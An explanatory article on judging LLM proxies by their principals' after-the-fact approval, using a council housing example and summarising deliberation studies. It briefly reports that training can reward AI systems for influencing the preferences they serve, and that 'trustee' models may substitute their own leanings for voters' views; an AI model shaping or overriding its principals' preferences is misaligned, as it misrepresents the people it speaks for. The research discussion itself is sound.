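# Retrospective endorsement as a test of whether a language-model proxy represented someone

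## What the test is and why it is used

Retrospective endorsement is the approval a person gives, after the fact, to what a language model said or agreed to on their behalf. The person is called the principal, and the model is the proxy, which has information about the principal and speaks, votes or makes agreements in their name. Researchers have had proxies discuss public policy and haggle over second-hand goods. The principal is usually absent from these conversations and cannot correct the proxy during them, so the obvious check is to show the principal the record afterwards and ask whether they approve.

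It is less obvious what the test is supposed to establish. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes representation as making an absent individual's preferences present in a decision through a proxy that takes part. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, points out that this mixes two jobs. A model acting for a person succeeds if the person feels well served, while a model standing in as the person succeeds if its answers match what the person would actually have said or done. A proxy does both at once. The person's satisfaction is good evidence that the proxy acted well for them, but much weaker evidence that it answered as they would have.

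### Four steps and a housing plan

Suppose a council wants to build flats on a disused bus depot and has more residents to consult than a hall can hold, so it gives each resident a language-model proxy. One resident, Ruth, rents across the road from the depot.

The council starts by having a chatbot interview Ruth for ten minutes. She says she wants homes on the site, no higher than four storeys, with half of them at rents local families can pay. She also wants to keep the parking spaces on her street. A careful designer would record a prior answer at this point, meaning the principal's own answer to the question at issue before she has seen anything from the proxy. Here the question is whether Ruth would accept a taller building in return for more cheap flats, but nobody asks her.

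Ruth's proxy then negotiates with her neighbours' proxies and one for the housing association. The association's proxy first proposes eight storeys, with a fifth of the flats at low rents. Ruth's proxy proposes four storeys, with half the flats at low rents, and argues that a tall block would shade the school playground, a point Ruth never raised. The parties agree on six storeys, the top two set back from the street, with a third of the flats at low rents. They drop the parking to make room for an entrance.

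Disclosure comes next: the step at which the principal sees the proxy's words, its concessions or the outcome. Ruth gets the whole transcript by email with the agreed plan at the top. (Had the council sent only a summary of the building, she might never have learned about the parking.)

Finally, the council asks whether she endorses what her proxy agreed to. She reads for four minutes and clicks yes. Some systems give users more options. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where users can also edit or withdraw what their proxy wrote.

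### What her yes could mean

The council would like to conclude that Ruth already held this view and would have made the same trade if someone had proposed it before the bargaining began. She may have, or she may have had no view about six storeys with a setback until she read about it. Fell chose home energy as a subject partly because it is unfamiliar and people tend not to hold strong, settled views on it, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is representing a preference or helping to form it. Many questions in planning disputes are unfamiliar in the same way.

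Alternatively, the transcript may have persuaded her. Suppose she wanted four storeys before reading it, but the exchange about rents convinced her that two more were worth it. Her endorsement is then sincere, but the proxy's own words produced the opinion she is endorsing. The transcript could also change her view without an argument, through anchoring, in which seeing a position pulls a person's later judgement towards it. A reader who sees "six storeys" presented as a settled figure may find six about right simply because it was the number on the page.

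Ruth may also have deferred to the machine, accepting its statement because of the supposed source rather than the content. She could easily have assumed that a system with the planning file and her interview had weighed matters she hadn't. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) makes this plausible by citing experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from another person. The finding applies only by analogy, because getting advice from a machine is not quite the same as having a machine speak in one's name.

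Ruth might also approve of her proxy's speech because its wording is general enough to suit almost anyone. Suppose the proxy's longest speech held that she "cares about the character of the area and wants change to be fair to everyone". Few people would reject that description of themselves. The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a general description as a precise account of oneself. Fell suspects it was at work in a study where people helped to build their own agents, and adds that watching the agent being tailored to them could have made it stronger. An other-person control is a comparison in which people rate the output of a proxy or group that did not represent them. If Ruth approves of the speech by a neighbour's proxy as readily as the speech by her own, her approval is weak evidence that her proxy captured her well.

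Finally, Ruth may not have noticed that the plan differs from what she asked for. She asked for half the flats at low rents and the plan has a third, but four minutes is not long to read a transcript. Psychologists use the term choice blindness for a more extreme failure, in which someone replaces a person's answer with a different one, presents it as the person's own, and the person does not notice. Ruth's case is milder because nobody set out to trick her, but the result on the council's spreadsheet is the same.

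A false acceptance is an endorsement of a statement that does not match the principal's view as it stood before disclosure. Persuasion, deference and inattention can each produce one. Endorsing a vague statement often isn't a false acceptance, because the statement may match Ruth's view, even if it also matches the view of everyone else on the street. The definition deliberately treats an endorsement that follows an honest change of mind the same way as one given through oversight. People disagree about whether a proxy should get credit for an honest change of mind that it brought about, and no definition can settle that dispute.

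More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Ruth may have half agreed beforehand, found one argument good and skimmed the rest. Fell describes three ways a person and their agent can come to agree: the agent moves towards the human, the human accepts or moves towards the agent's position, or both happen together. Ruth's click of approval looks the same in all three cases. How much it should raise anyone's confidence that the proxy represented her can be calculated as a probability, and depends on how often she would also have approved a transcript that got her wrong.

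A refusal is not much easier to interpret than an endorsement. Ruth might strike out a line because the proxy invented it, or because it was accurate and she didn't like how it looked. *AI and My Values* (2026) showed people an AI-generated portrait of their values. Where the portrait differed from what they had reported about themselves, the study asked whether the difference revealed a blind spot in their self-knowledge or a limitation of the AI.

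### Statements, concessions and the outcome

In the question "Do you endorse this?", "this" could refer to at least three things in Ruth's transcript, and she can reasonably answer differently for each.

A statement is something the proxy asserts as Ruth's view, such as that four storeys would be enough, and she can say whether it matches what she thinks. A concession is something the proxy gave up, such as the parking. Here she has to judge whether she would have given it up for what the proxy got in return, rather than whether it matches her view, since she plainly wanted to keep the parking and the proxy knew it. The proxy had little information about this if the interview recorded only her wishes and not how much each one mattered. The outcome is the plan itself, which all the proxies made together, so Ruth's proxy may have had hardly any influence on it.

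She can therefore approve every statement her proxy made and still reject a concession, such as giving up the parking. She can also find each concession tolerable when she reads it in the transcript but reject the plan, because the extra floors, the lower share of cheap flats and the lost parking add up to more than she would have given up for it. Or she can be delighted with the plan but object to something her proxy said along the way. For example, she may dislike people bringing children into planning arguments, and her proxy may have raised concerns about the playground. If the council asks only about the plan, it will record her approval and won't learn of that objection.

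Ruth's verdict on the outcome also depends on what she thinks would have happened without it. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, define a contract as an agreement that people freely join because each expects to end up better off than under their best outside option. Six storeys looks like a success to Ruth if she believes the alternative was eight, but she may not endorse it if she believes the depot would have stayed empty, even though the proxy said the same words in both cases. A designer who wants to learn about the proxy from her answer has to tell her what the alternative was, or at least find out what she thought it was.

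Some researchers have asked separately about the different things a person might endorse. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked participants whether they felt well represented and, separately, whether the collective result was fair even if their own value had not won. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees, participants rated individual deals and also ranked the full bundles of goods their agents had traded. People whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices on average but still rated their deals as fair. People can therefore approve of individual deals even when their agents have done measurably worse for them.

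### Why designers want it

Retrospective endorsement is used partly because it takes less work than other tests. Checking a proxy against what people really do requires getting people to do it, which is the work the proxy was meant to save. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind, between simulated discussion in a Korean policy setting and a real deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a group of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. A held-out question takes less work. The designer puts the same question separately to principal and proxy, and neither sees the other's answer. But this still requires a second survey, and the question has to resemble the decision closely enough for the comparison to be meaningful. Asking Ruth took only four minutes of her time. If the council treats her yes as permission to run the proxy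 on the next plan without her, it saves more work, but it also relies on that one click for questions she has never seen.

The test also doesn't require the designer to say what Ruth's view "really" was. Jarrett and colleagues offer a far stricter standard, under which a good proxy leads the decision process to outcomes with the same expected payoff as the person's own participation would have produced. To apply it to the depot, the council would need to know how Ruth would have bargained and what each possible plan was worth to her, and it knows neither. Fell's practical argument for making the principal the judge instead is that, where no comparable human data exist, people who help design their agents can say whether the agents reflect them, potentially in any scenario. That is a real advantage, but the principal's judgment is an awkward measure because she has just read the proxy's arguments.

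The test also gives the represented person the last word, which matters to anyone who thinks a proxy needs authority as well as accuracy. Klingefjord and colleagues count a set of values for steering an AI model as legitimate only if the people affected by the model "recognize and endorse" them. In their procedure, a chatbot interviews a participant and drafts a card describing one of their values, and the participant edits the card until satisfied, before it is used. Ruth is asked after the deal, so she has a veto only if saying no would reopen the bargaining; if it would just lower the council's satisfaction score, her answer is only feedback. The agents in Anthropic's market closed their deals without asking anyone for approval, and the company collected opinions later, though it says this is not how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

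### Simulated agreement as a source of rules for AI

Levine and colleagues want AI systems to act on agreements that people with different values would reach under fair conditions, an approach known as contractualism. Bringing everyone together for each decision is impractical, so they propose a range of shortcuts, including simulating the bargain. In their formal version, the ideal arrangement maximises the product of everyone's gains, with each person's gain measured against what they would have had without cooperating. Multiplying the gains usefully gives a score of zero to any arrangement that leaves one party with no gain, however well the others do. But it requires a number for each person's gain, which nobody can observe directly in a stranger. An obvious substitute is the person's verdict on the finished bargain.

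Their practical proposal looks much like the council's. Each AI debater represents one stakeholder, the debaters produce a bargain, and a human committee accepts or rejects it. Developers could then use the accepted bargains to train AI systems. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, have already taken members of the public through all four steps, with AI safety budgets as the subject of the bargain.

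A mistaken yes is more serious when the bargain is used to train a model. Ruth's would affect one depot, but a bargain used in training can shape how the model behaves in cases the committee never considered, and by then nobody may remember which acceptance the behavior came from. The design also has a gap, because Levine and colleagues do not specify that the committee must consist of the people the debaters spoke for. Outsiders can judge whether a bargain looks reasonable, but they have no special knowledge of whether the tenants' debater argued as the tenants would have, so someone has to ask the tenants.

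## What "represented" can mean and how much a yes can show

The council has to decide what it means for a proxy to represent Ruth before it can treat her yes as evidence that hers did. People who build proxies use at least three standards and often don't say which. On a speech standard, the proxy should have said what Ruth would have said. On an outcome standard, it should have produced the plan that would have resulted if she had attended herself. On a considered-view standard, it should have expressed the view she would hold after hearing the arguments, which may differ from the one she gave in her interview.

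### Where the standards come apart

Ruth's proxy failed the speech standard when it mentioned the playground, because Ruth would never have done so. But it passed the outcome standard if nobody cared about the shade and the bargain would still have ended at six storeys with Ruth in the room.

Conversely, a proxy can write almost exactly what someone would have written and still get her a worse result. Suppose the proxy wrote twenty messages, and nineteen were almost word for word what Ruth would have written. In the twentieth it gave up the parking, where she would have held out and won. The proxy would score 95% if each message were graded separately.

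Now suppose a neighbour's proxy produced a survey showing empty parking spaces on Ruth's street at every hour of the day. Ruth is stubborn in meetings and changes her mind a week later. If her proxy had kept defending the parking, it would have spoken exactly as she would have that night but would not have expressed the view she was going to reach.

A person can even benefit from a proxy that misstates their preference. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models each person's preference as a single number. A proxy reports a weighted average of that number and the language model's prior, which is its starting guess about people in general. The more the person tells the proxy, the more weight their own number gets. The group then averages the proxies' reports. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are planning a weekend activity.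 Alice wants it to be 80% introverted and Bob wants it to be 30% introverted. If they met and split the difference, they would settle on 55%.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's prior is 60% and each proxy weights the prior and its principal's preference equally. Alice wants 80% and Bob wants 30%, so their proxies ask for 70% and 45%, and the group settles on the midpoint, 57.5%. Accurate proxies would have settled on 55%. Alice therefore ends up closer to what she wanted even though her proxy understated her preference by ten points, because the prior moved Bob's proxy by fifteen. She would have good reason to endorse the result, and we could not tell from her endorsement that her proxy had misstated her preference.

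The considered-view standard is the hardest to apply, because nobody can look up what Ruth would think after a week's reflection. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea from political theory. A delegate votes as the people they represent would vote, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is good for those people. The study gave several language models 100 invented voter biographies. As a delegate, the model predicted each voter's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off each option would leave the voter in the short and long term, then chose the one with the higher weighted total.

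For the same voters, average support for more immigration was 59% when the models acted as delegates and 92% when they acted as trustees weighted towards the long term. The models also favoured more immigration when asked without reference to a voter, so the trustee votes may reflect the models' own leanings more than insight into the voters. On questions where experts largely agree, trustee votes moved towards the expert view, with support for restricting carbon emissions rising from 75% to nearly 100%.

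A trustee serves someone's interests, which can differ from their considered view, since people can hear every argument and still vote against their own interests. Fulay and colleagues point to a closer match in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition", the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to think. Their experiment can't show whether the models identified those values, because the voters were invented and nobody could ask them.

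Designers can mix the standards in a single prompt. Anthis and colleagues told each proxy never to attribute unexpressed views to its principal. They also let it change the position it argued for if the discussion refuted the principal's reasons, as long as it presented the change as a guess about what the principal might think. That guess can be wrong. In one set of simulated debates in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 47% of the agents had changed sides by the third round. This is not evidence that real people with the same profiles would have changed sides too.

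### Three degrees of equivalence

Jarrett and colleagues define the outcome standard exactly. Each participant has a type, which determines how much they value every possible outcome, and a behaviour, which gives the probability of each thing they might say at each point in the conversation. A mechanism turns what everyone says into the next state of the conversation and eventually into an outcome. For the depot, the mechanism is the bargaining procedure.

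The strictest form of equivalence, identical conditional behaviour, requires the proxy to be exactly as likely as Ruth to say any given thing at every point the conversation could reach. This is too strict, since a proxy that writes "hello" where Ruth would write "hi" fails. Jarrett and colleagues also think that comparing messages one at a time can miss something important, because real proxies never match perfectly and small differences can compound as each message affects the next.

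Identical transitions are a looser requirement. At every point in the conversation, and for every mechanism in an agreed set, one more step with the proxy must give the same expected score as one more step with Ruth. This must hold for every agreed way of scoring what happens next.

Equal expected payoffs are an even looser standard. This standard compares only how much the participants can expect to value the outcome of the conversation. Ruth's proxy may argue in its own way, and may bring up the playground, as long as she and her neighbours can expect to do as well as if she had come in person.

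Under a mild technical condition, each of these classes contains the one before it. A proxy that behaves identically produces identical transitions, and if every transition matches, so does the end result. The reverse fails whenever some part of what people say, such as the greeting, has no effect on the payoffs. Jarrett and colleagues also prove that if the designer allows every conceivable mechanism and every way of scoring, only identical behaviour produces identical transitions, because some combination of mechanism and scoring will always distinguish "hello" from "hi".

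They choose equal payoffs as the right notion of representation and build a measure from it, which they call representativity. It compares the expected payoffs with Ruth present and with the proxy in her place, for every procedure in which the proxy might have to act and every way of valuing outcomes under consideration. The score is the largest gap, so lower is better. If the proxy does as well as Ruth in open discussion but accepts every take-it-or-leave-it offer, its score is the loss from accepting them, however rare such offers are.

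Low and colleagues summarise this standard as reaching the same collective outcome the person would have reached. Strictly, only the payoffs have to match, so two different plans for the depot would count as equivalent if each person involved valued them equally.

### A test on written debates

To test whether language models could meet such a standard, Jarrett and colleagues used an existing collection of debates among people in the United Kingdom. In each debate, three to five people considered a divisive question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediator model drafted a consensus statement, each person critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The collection covered 1,662 debates and 2,290 people, and included 6,872 opinions, each paired with a critique by the same person.

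The proxies replaced people only in writing the critiques. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, by training them further on real critiques to raise the probability the models assigned to those critiques. Each proxy received the question, the draft, the person's opinion, and that person's writing on other questions. When the researchers compared possible inputs, a person's writing on other questions helped far more than their demographic details. The researchers then tested the proxies on 330 debates with 462 people, none of whom had appeared in the training data.

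One participant in the wealth-tax debate worried that too severe a tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned proxy's critique included the same worry. The smaller one wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. The participant might well have endorsed that comment, though almost anyone could have written it.

Fine-tuning made the models assign higher probability to what people had written. To test the effect on outcomes, the researchers had the mediator revise its draft twice, once from the real critiques and once with proxies replacing either one person or the whole group. A separate payoff model predicted how strongly each replaced person would agree with each version. Proxies without fine-tuning lowered predicted agreement significantly, while fine-tuned proxies lowered it little or not at all.

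A large language model also judged the revised statements against the ones based on real critiques. When a proxy replaced one person, the judge rated all the proxies about equally, and even the weakest fell only 13 percentage points short of the best possible score. When proxies replaced everyone, the weakest proxy's shortfall grew to 30 points, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the rest. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that replacing one person had so little effect because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. This is a weakness in the outcome standard, because if the mediator ignores unusual critiques, a person with an unusual view would not have changed the result by taking part, and so a proxy that garbles that view still meets the standard.

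The experiment also tested something easier than the definition requires. It used one mediator and one payoff model and averaged the differences, whereas representativity is a worst case over many mechanisms. The researchers used the payoff model in place of the participants' approval and did not go back to ask them. Their alternative to asking Ruth still requires asking her, because Jarrett and colleagues concede that the fidelity of any representative is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement".

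### When the preference itself changes

Every payoff in this account depends on a fixed type. Ruth can respond to what others say, and even concede a point, but the value she places on each plan stays the same throughout the discussion. Suppose she would have given the six-storey plan 40 out of 100 before the discussion and 65 after hearing about rents. A proxy that secured six storeys did poorly if the 40 counts and rather well if the 65 does. The equations allow her only one value for each plan, so they cannot settle which figure to use. Chen and colleagues make the same simplification.

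It leaves out the changes in preference that can happen during the process. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues divided the budget differently after the process than before it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses the general problem of which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change over time. The paper considers eight possible notions of alignment and finds that common training methods can reward a system for influencing the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

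*Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes one answer, which it calls reflective endorsement, in which a person judges the whole course of events by the preferences they hold at the end. Their dissatisfaction is high if they would then prefer some readily available change to what happened. Retrospective endorsement does roughly this in practice, so the council has made the later Ruth the judge, perhaps without meaning to.

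When a user of HABERMOLT, a working platform, corrects something their proxy wrote, Low and colleagues also cannot tell whether the proxy misrepresented the user or the user has since changed their mind. They suggest asking the user which it was.

### What a yes adds

Suppose the council chooses Ruth's view before disclosure as its standard and records her prior answers. A statement by her proxy is a match if it agrees with her prior answer and a mismatch otherwise. We can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how strongly her yes indicates a match. That depends on how much more often she says yes to a match than to a mismatch.

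In an invented example, Ruth's proxy makes 100 statements, 60 of which match her view. She endorses 95% of the matches and 70% of the mismatches (her false acceptance rate).

| | Ruth says yes | Ruth says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement matches her view | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Statement does not match | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Before Ruth answers, a statement has a 60% chance of being a match. She says yes to 85 statements, of which 57 are matches, so a yes raises the probability of a match only from 60% to 67% (57/85). She says no to 15, of which 12 are mismatches, so a no raises the probability of a mismatch from 40% to 80%.

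Ruth is only about 1.4 times as likely to say yes to a match as to a mismatch (95% against 70%), but she is six times as likely to say no to a mismatch as to a match (30% against 5%). Because she says yes to most mismatches too, her rare refusals are stronger evidence than her approvals.

If Ruth's false acceptance rate were 20%, she would endorse 8 mismatches instead of 28, and 57 of her 65 endorsements (88%) would be matches. The higher share would come from Ruth being less willing to approve things she didn't think, not from a better proxy.

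A no from Ruth is strong evidence of a mismatch only if she rarely rejects accurate statements. Suppose she endorsed 80% of the matches rather than 95%, and still endorsed 70% of the mismatches. She would then reject 12 matches and 12 mismatches, so when she said no, the council would have to treat a match and a mismatch as equally likely.

The 60% starting figure is also invented, but it isn't absurd. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries. They gave one AI agent a person's 13 earlier choices and another the person's written instructions, then compared each agent's predictions with 13 new choices the person made separately. The agent given earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, and the agent given instructions matched 71%. Random guessing would match about half. If the calculation above starts from 74%, with false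 acceptance back at 70%, a yes raises the figure to 79%.

Ellis and Huang also asked people which of the two agents should decide for them, with real money at stake. Participants picked the more accurate agent no more often than chance. This is a reason not to assume that people can easily tell which proxy represents them better, but it was not retrospective endorsement, because participants chose before seeing what either agent had decided.

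The false acceptance rate also depends on the standard. If Ruth says yes after honestly changing her mind, her yes is a false acceptance when judged against her prior answer but may be correct when judged against her considered view. A council that measures the rate against one standard therefore can't reuse it for another.

A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. In the example, Ruth approves 85% of what her proxy said. Assume, as before, that she endorses 95% of the statements that match her view. If she also accepts 20% of those that don't, about 87% of the proxy's statements must have matched. If she accepts 70% of mismatches, only 60% matched. If she accepts 85% of them, none matched, because she would have approved just as many statements from a proxy that was wrong every time.

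Asking more residents doesn't solve the problem. With ten thousand answers, the council would know precisely that the approval rate is 85%, but it still wouldn't know which of these proxies it had. It would need the false acceptance rate to tell, which it could estimate by showing people some statements known to be wrong. It shouldn't assume the rate is low, given how often people miss the swap in choice-blindness experiments.

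## How experiments and platforms put the question to people

The way people are asked probably affects how readily they approve a statement that gets them wrong. Researchers and designers have tried three approaches. Some have asked people whether their own proxy represented them. Others have shown people a text that a model wrote from a group's opinions and asked whether they approve of it. One public platform leaves each proxy's words open to correction and relies on people to object.

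### Asking people about their own proxy

Anthis and colleagues asked 746 people in the United States about proxies that had argued for them. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and set quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation to match the US population. They excluded another 68 people who finished the study but failed an attention check.

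Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic in AI safety. The task each time was to divide a budget among four priorities. For deepfakes, the priorities were better detection tools, lessons in spotting fakes, punishments for people who post them, and a right to have AI content that resembles you taken down. In direct discussion, the participant joined a group chat with four AI agents playing other people. In the proxy process, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a similar chat. In the comparison process, which had no discussion, a single AI system interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with invented people, and worked out a budget on its own.

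The researchers chose budgets because simulated people in earlier trials had accepted written policies so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest round allowed. In a budget, more money for detection means less for something else, so people have a reason to object.

In a short interview, the agent asked how to divide the money and then asked two follow-up questions. Its instructions barred it from asking for percentages. In the chat, each agent sent three messages, most of which were meant to be 5 to 15 words long, so a participant had perhaps fifty words from their proxy to judge. After each round, a separate model, the Policy Writer, drafted or revised the budget.

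The proxy's instructions barred it from accepting or rejecting a proposal on the participant's behalf, though it could say what the participant would probably accept. Participants could therefore judge their proxy's statements and the resulting budget, but unlike Ruth with her parking, they had no concessions to judge.

Participants followed the chat as it happened and, after each round, rated how much they liked the process so far. After finishing all three processes, they answered direct questions about their AI agent. One was "Did your AI agent represent your opinions accurately?", rated from 1 (very inaccurately) to 10 (very accurately). Another was "Did your AI agent say things that you wouldn't say?", rated from 1 (nothing) to 10 (all of it).

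Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. This is a good result for the proxies, but the questions are easier to pass than they look. The accuracy question calls for a single rating of everything the proxy said, so a good message can make up for a bad one. The other question can detect inventions, such as the playground in Ruth's case, but not omissions. If Ruth's proxy had never mentioned the parking, she could still truthfully answer that it had said nothing she wouldn't say.

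Some participants had also met their proxy first and then worked through two more topics before rating it. By then they had read on one page that the agent would "represent your views" and in a question that it had "advocated for your views". Both phrases take for granted part of what the accuracy question is meant to measure. These participants also had no other proxy to compare theirs with, because only simulated people judged the results of groups they had not been in.

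Another item in the same survey asked participants whether their agent had defended their opinions more than they would have, adapted them more, or behaved as they would. Half of the participants saw the scale reversed, so a habit of choosing the right-hand end would not favour either answer. This item deserves wider use because a proxy could state Ruth's opinion perfectly and then abandon it much sooner than she would have, which an accuracy rating might not reveal.

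### Satisfaction is a separate matter

The researchers also asked people how satisfied they were with each process. On a scale from 1 to 10, direct discussion averaged 7.6, proxies 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that proxies closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% corresponds to a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, and their other satisfaction ratings give lower figures.

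| When and how people answered | Proxies' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Satisfaction, after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, all three compared at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Fairness, after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The leads are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The processes rank in the same order on all three satisfaction measures, but the gap between using a proxy and taking part in person varies considerably from one measure to another. On fairness, the small difference between proxies and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

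Perceived inaccuracy doesn't seem to be why people preferred to speak for themselves. When the researchers controlled for participants' answers to the two direct questions, those answers explained almost none of the satisfaction gap between proxies and direct discussion. This may be partly because most people gave their proxy good marks, and marks that vary so little can't explain much of the gap. Another reason, suggested by participants' comments, may be that some of them missed taking part. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". A council with low satisfaction scores could therefore make its proxies more accurate without raising those scores.

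People may also come to favour a proxy because it pushes hard for them, whether or not it understands them well. The researchers gave each agent a random cooperativeness score from 1 to 10, which changed how hard the agent pushed but gave it no extra information about the person. People whose agents were less cooperative more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves.

A more charitable explanation is that an agent which refuses to compromise keeps repeating what the person told it, and so may be more faithful by the end of the discussion. In the simulations, less cooperative agents also moved the final budget closer to what the person they represented wanted. The evidence for the effect in humans is modest (p = 0.020). Oddly, people with less cooperative agents also rated the single AI system higher relative to direct discussion, although their agent played no part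 in that system.

Some approval comes from the person's own habits. Participants who scored higher on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, were more satisfied with all three processes, as were people who already liked AI. Because everyone in this study rated all three processes, a person's general generosity largely cancels out when we compare their ratings. The council asks Ruth about one proxy, once, so it can't separate her opinion of the proxy from her willingness to be nice.

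### Budgets before and after

Participants divided the budget before and after each process, so the study has a prior answer for every person on every topic. On average, people's budgets changed by 15.4 points in direct discussion and by 13.9 points when a proxy spoke for them. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers measured the distance between two budgets by adding up the differences and halving the total. On that measure, moving 15 points from detection to punishment counts as a 15-point change.

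Some of the average change of nearly 14 points probably reflects inconsistent answers, so it doesn't measure how much the proxy process changed people's minds. If someone asks Ruth to split 100 points among four things she has never ranked, distracts her for ten minutes and asks again, her numbers will probably differ even though her opinion hasn't changed. These differences don't cancel out across participants, because the researchers averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction. The average would therefore be above zero if even one person answered inconsistently.

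The usual way to measure random inconsistency is an untreated retest, in which a group divides the budget, does something unrelated and divides it again. Anthis and colleagues describe no such group. Subtracting its figure from 13.9 would not give the real change anyway, because inconsistency and real change, if unrelated, combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. If inconsistency alone moved budgets by 12 points, an invented figure, a real change of 7 points would produce the total of 13.9, since √(12² + 7²) ≈ 13.9. On the same assumption, the 15.4 points for direct discussion would imply a real change of nearly 10.

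People changed their budgets more when they argued for themselves than when a proxy argued for them, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). The difference is more reliable than the figure for either process, because ordinary inconsistency should affect both about equally. But it doesn't isolate the effect of arguing in person, because only the proxy process included an interview.

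These shifts also make the accuracy question ambiguous. If a participant's opinions changed during the process, "your opinions" could mean the ones they told the interviewer or the ones they held when they answered the question, and each participant has to decide which.

### Approving a text written for the group

In other experiments, people speak for themselves and an AI system writes a statement on behalf of the whole group. One such system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works much as the debates that Jarrett and colleagues used, in which people wrote opinions and then critiqued a model's draft. One language model writes several candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts how much each participant will approve of each statement and ranks the statements for that person, as *Democratic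 AI is Possible* (2024) explains. The system looks for a statement that is likely to win broad approval.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that when people compared the machine's statements with ones that human mediators had written, more than 56% preferred the machine's. If people had been indifferent, the figure would have been about 50%, so the advantage is real but fairly small. The question was also comparative, and someone can prefer one statement to another without thinking that either expresses their view.

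A later paper that Tessler also led, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), reports that participants approved of statements more after the critique round. The increase remained after the researchers accounted for the added time and effort, which could have raised approval because people tend to like things they have worked on. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start. The researchers take this as a sign that some people changed their beliefs, so some participants may have been approving a statement that matched their new opinion better than the opinion they had written down.

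The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, but its revised statements tended to give the minority more than its share. Approval still rose, so some members of the majority may have approved texts that had moved away from their own opinions, perhaps because they thought it fair to include everyone.

People may reasonably approve a group statement because it describes the group fairly, even if they disagree with it themselves, so their approval can't tell us whether a proxy represented them. Suppose a mediator wrote that "residents can accept six storeys if the rents are low enough". Ruth might approve this as a fair account of her street while still wanting four storeys herself. If her own proxy had told the meeting that Ruth could accept six storeys, she could rightly complain.

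A participant in the Habermas Machine also writes their own opinion and critique. The machine can summarise these badly, but it starts from the participant's own words. A proxy may give the mediator an opinion the person doesn't hold. One proxy's mistake may hardly affect the final text, as in the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues. In that case, Ruth's approval of the text would be almost no evidence that her proxy had represented her.

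Sara Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which is meant to come closer to individual representation. Low and colleagues describe it as a way to choose a set of statements that represents people's free-form opinions proportionally, with mathematical guarantees. Roughly, if five statements are chosen for 100 people, a group of 20 who think alike should get one. Ruth would need to find one statement in the set that she recognised as hers, and would not have to approve a compromise with the whole street.

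This makes her approval more informative, but she would share the statement with about 19 other people, so it could capture what they have in common and leave out her parking space. The method also has to estimate what people would think of new statements from what they have already said, and that estimate can be wrong for someone with an unusual combination of views.

Approval is also a weaker test when a system chooses its text by predicting approval. If the Habermas Machine selects the draft that people are most likely to endorse, their later endorsement mainly tests that prediction. Low and Duys, two builders of the public proxy platform HABERMOLT, have the same worry about their own system, in which proxies write candidate statements and rank them all to determine a winner. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, they compare the process to a popularity contest that favours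 bland statements nobody objects to.

Low and colleagues tested this worry on ten of the platform's discussions. They produced statements in ten ways and had two language models judge how well each statement represented the proxies and how easily a policymaker could act on it. To judge representation, the judges compared each statement with a plain summary written by a single model. HABERMOLT's own method won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other. But its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how actionable they were.

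When the researchers told a model to be specific, its statements scored much higher for being actionable, at 3.9 and 2.9. But the two judges disagreed about representation, with one preferring the specific statement to the plain summary 26% of the time and the other 87%. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between being representative and being actionable. The first judge's verdicts clearly support this, but the second judge's suggest that a specific statement is hardly less representative. The people whose proxies took part didn't rate any of these statements, so we don't know which judge they would have agreed with.

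*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* finds that critics of the Habermas Machine commonly argue that endorsement alone is not enough. They think participants must also be able to trace, contest and change how a system has represented their contributions.

### An open right to correct

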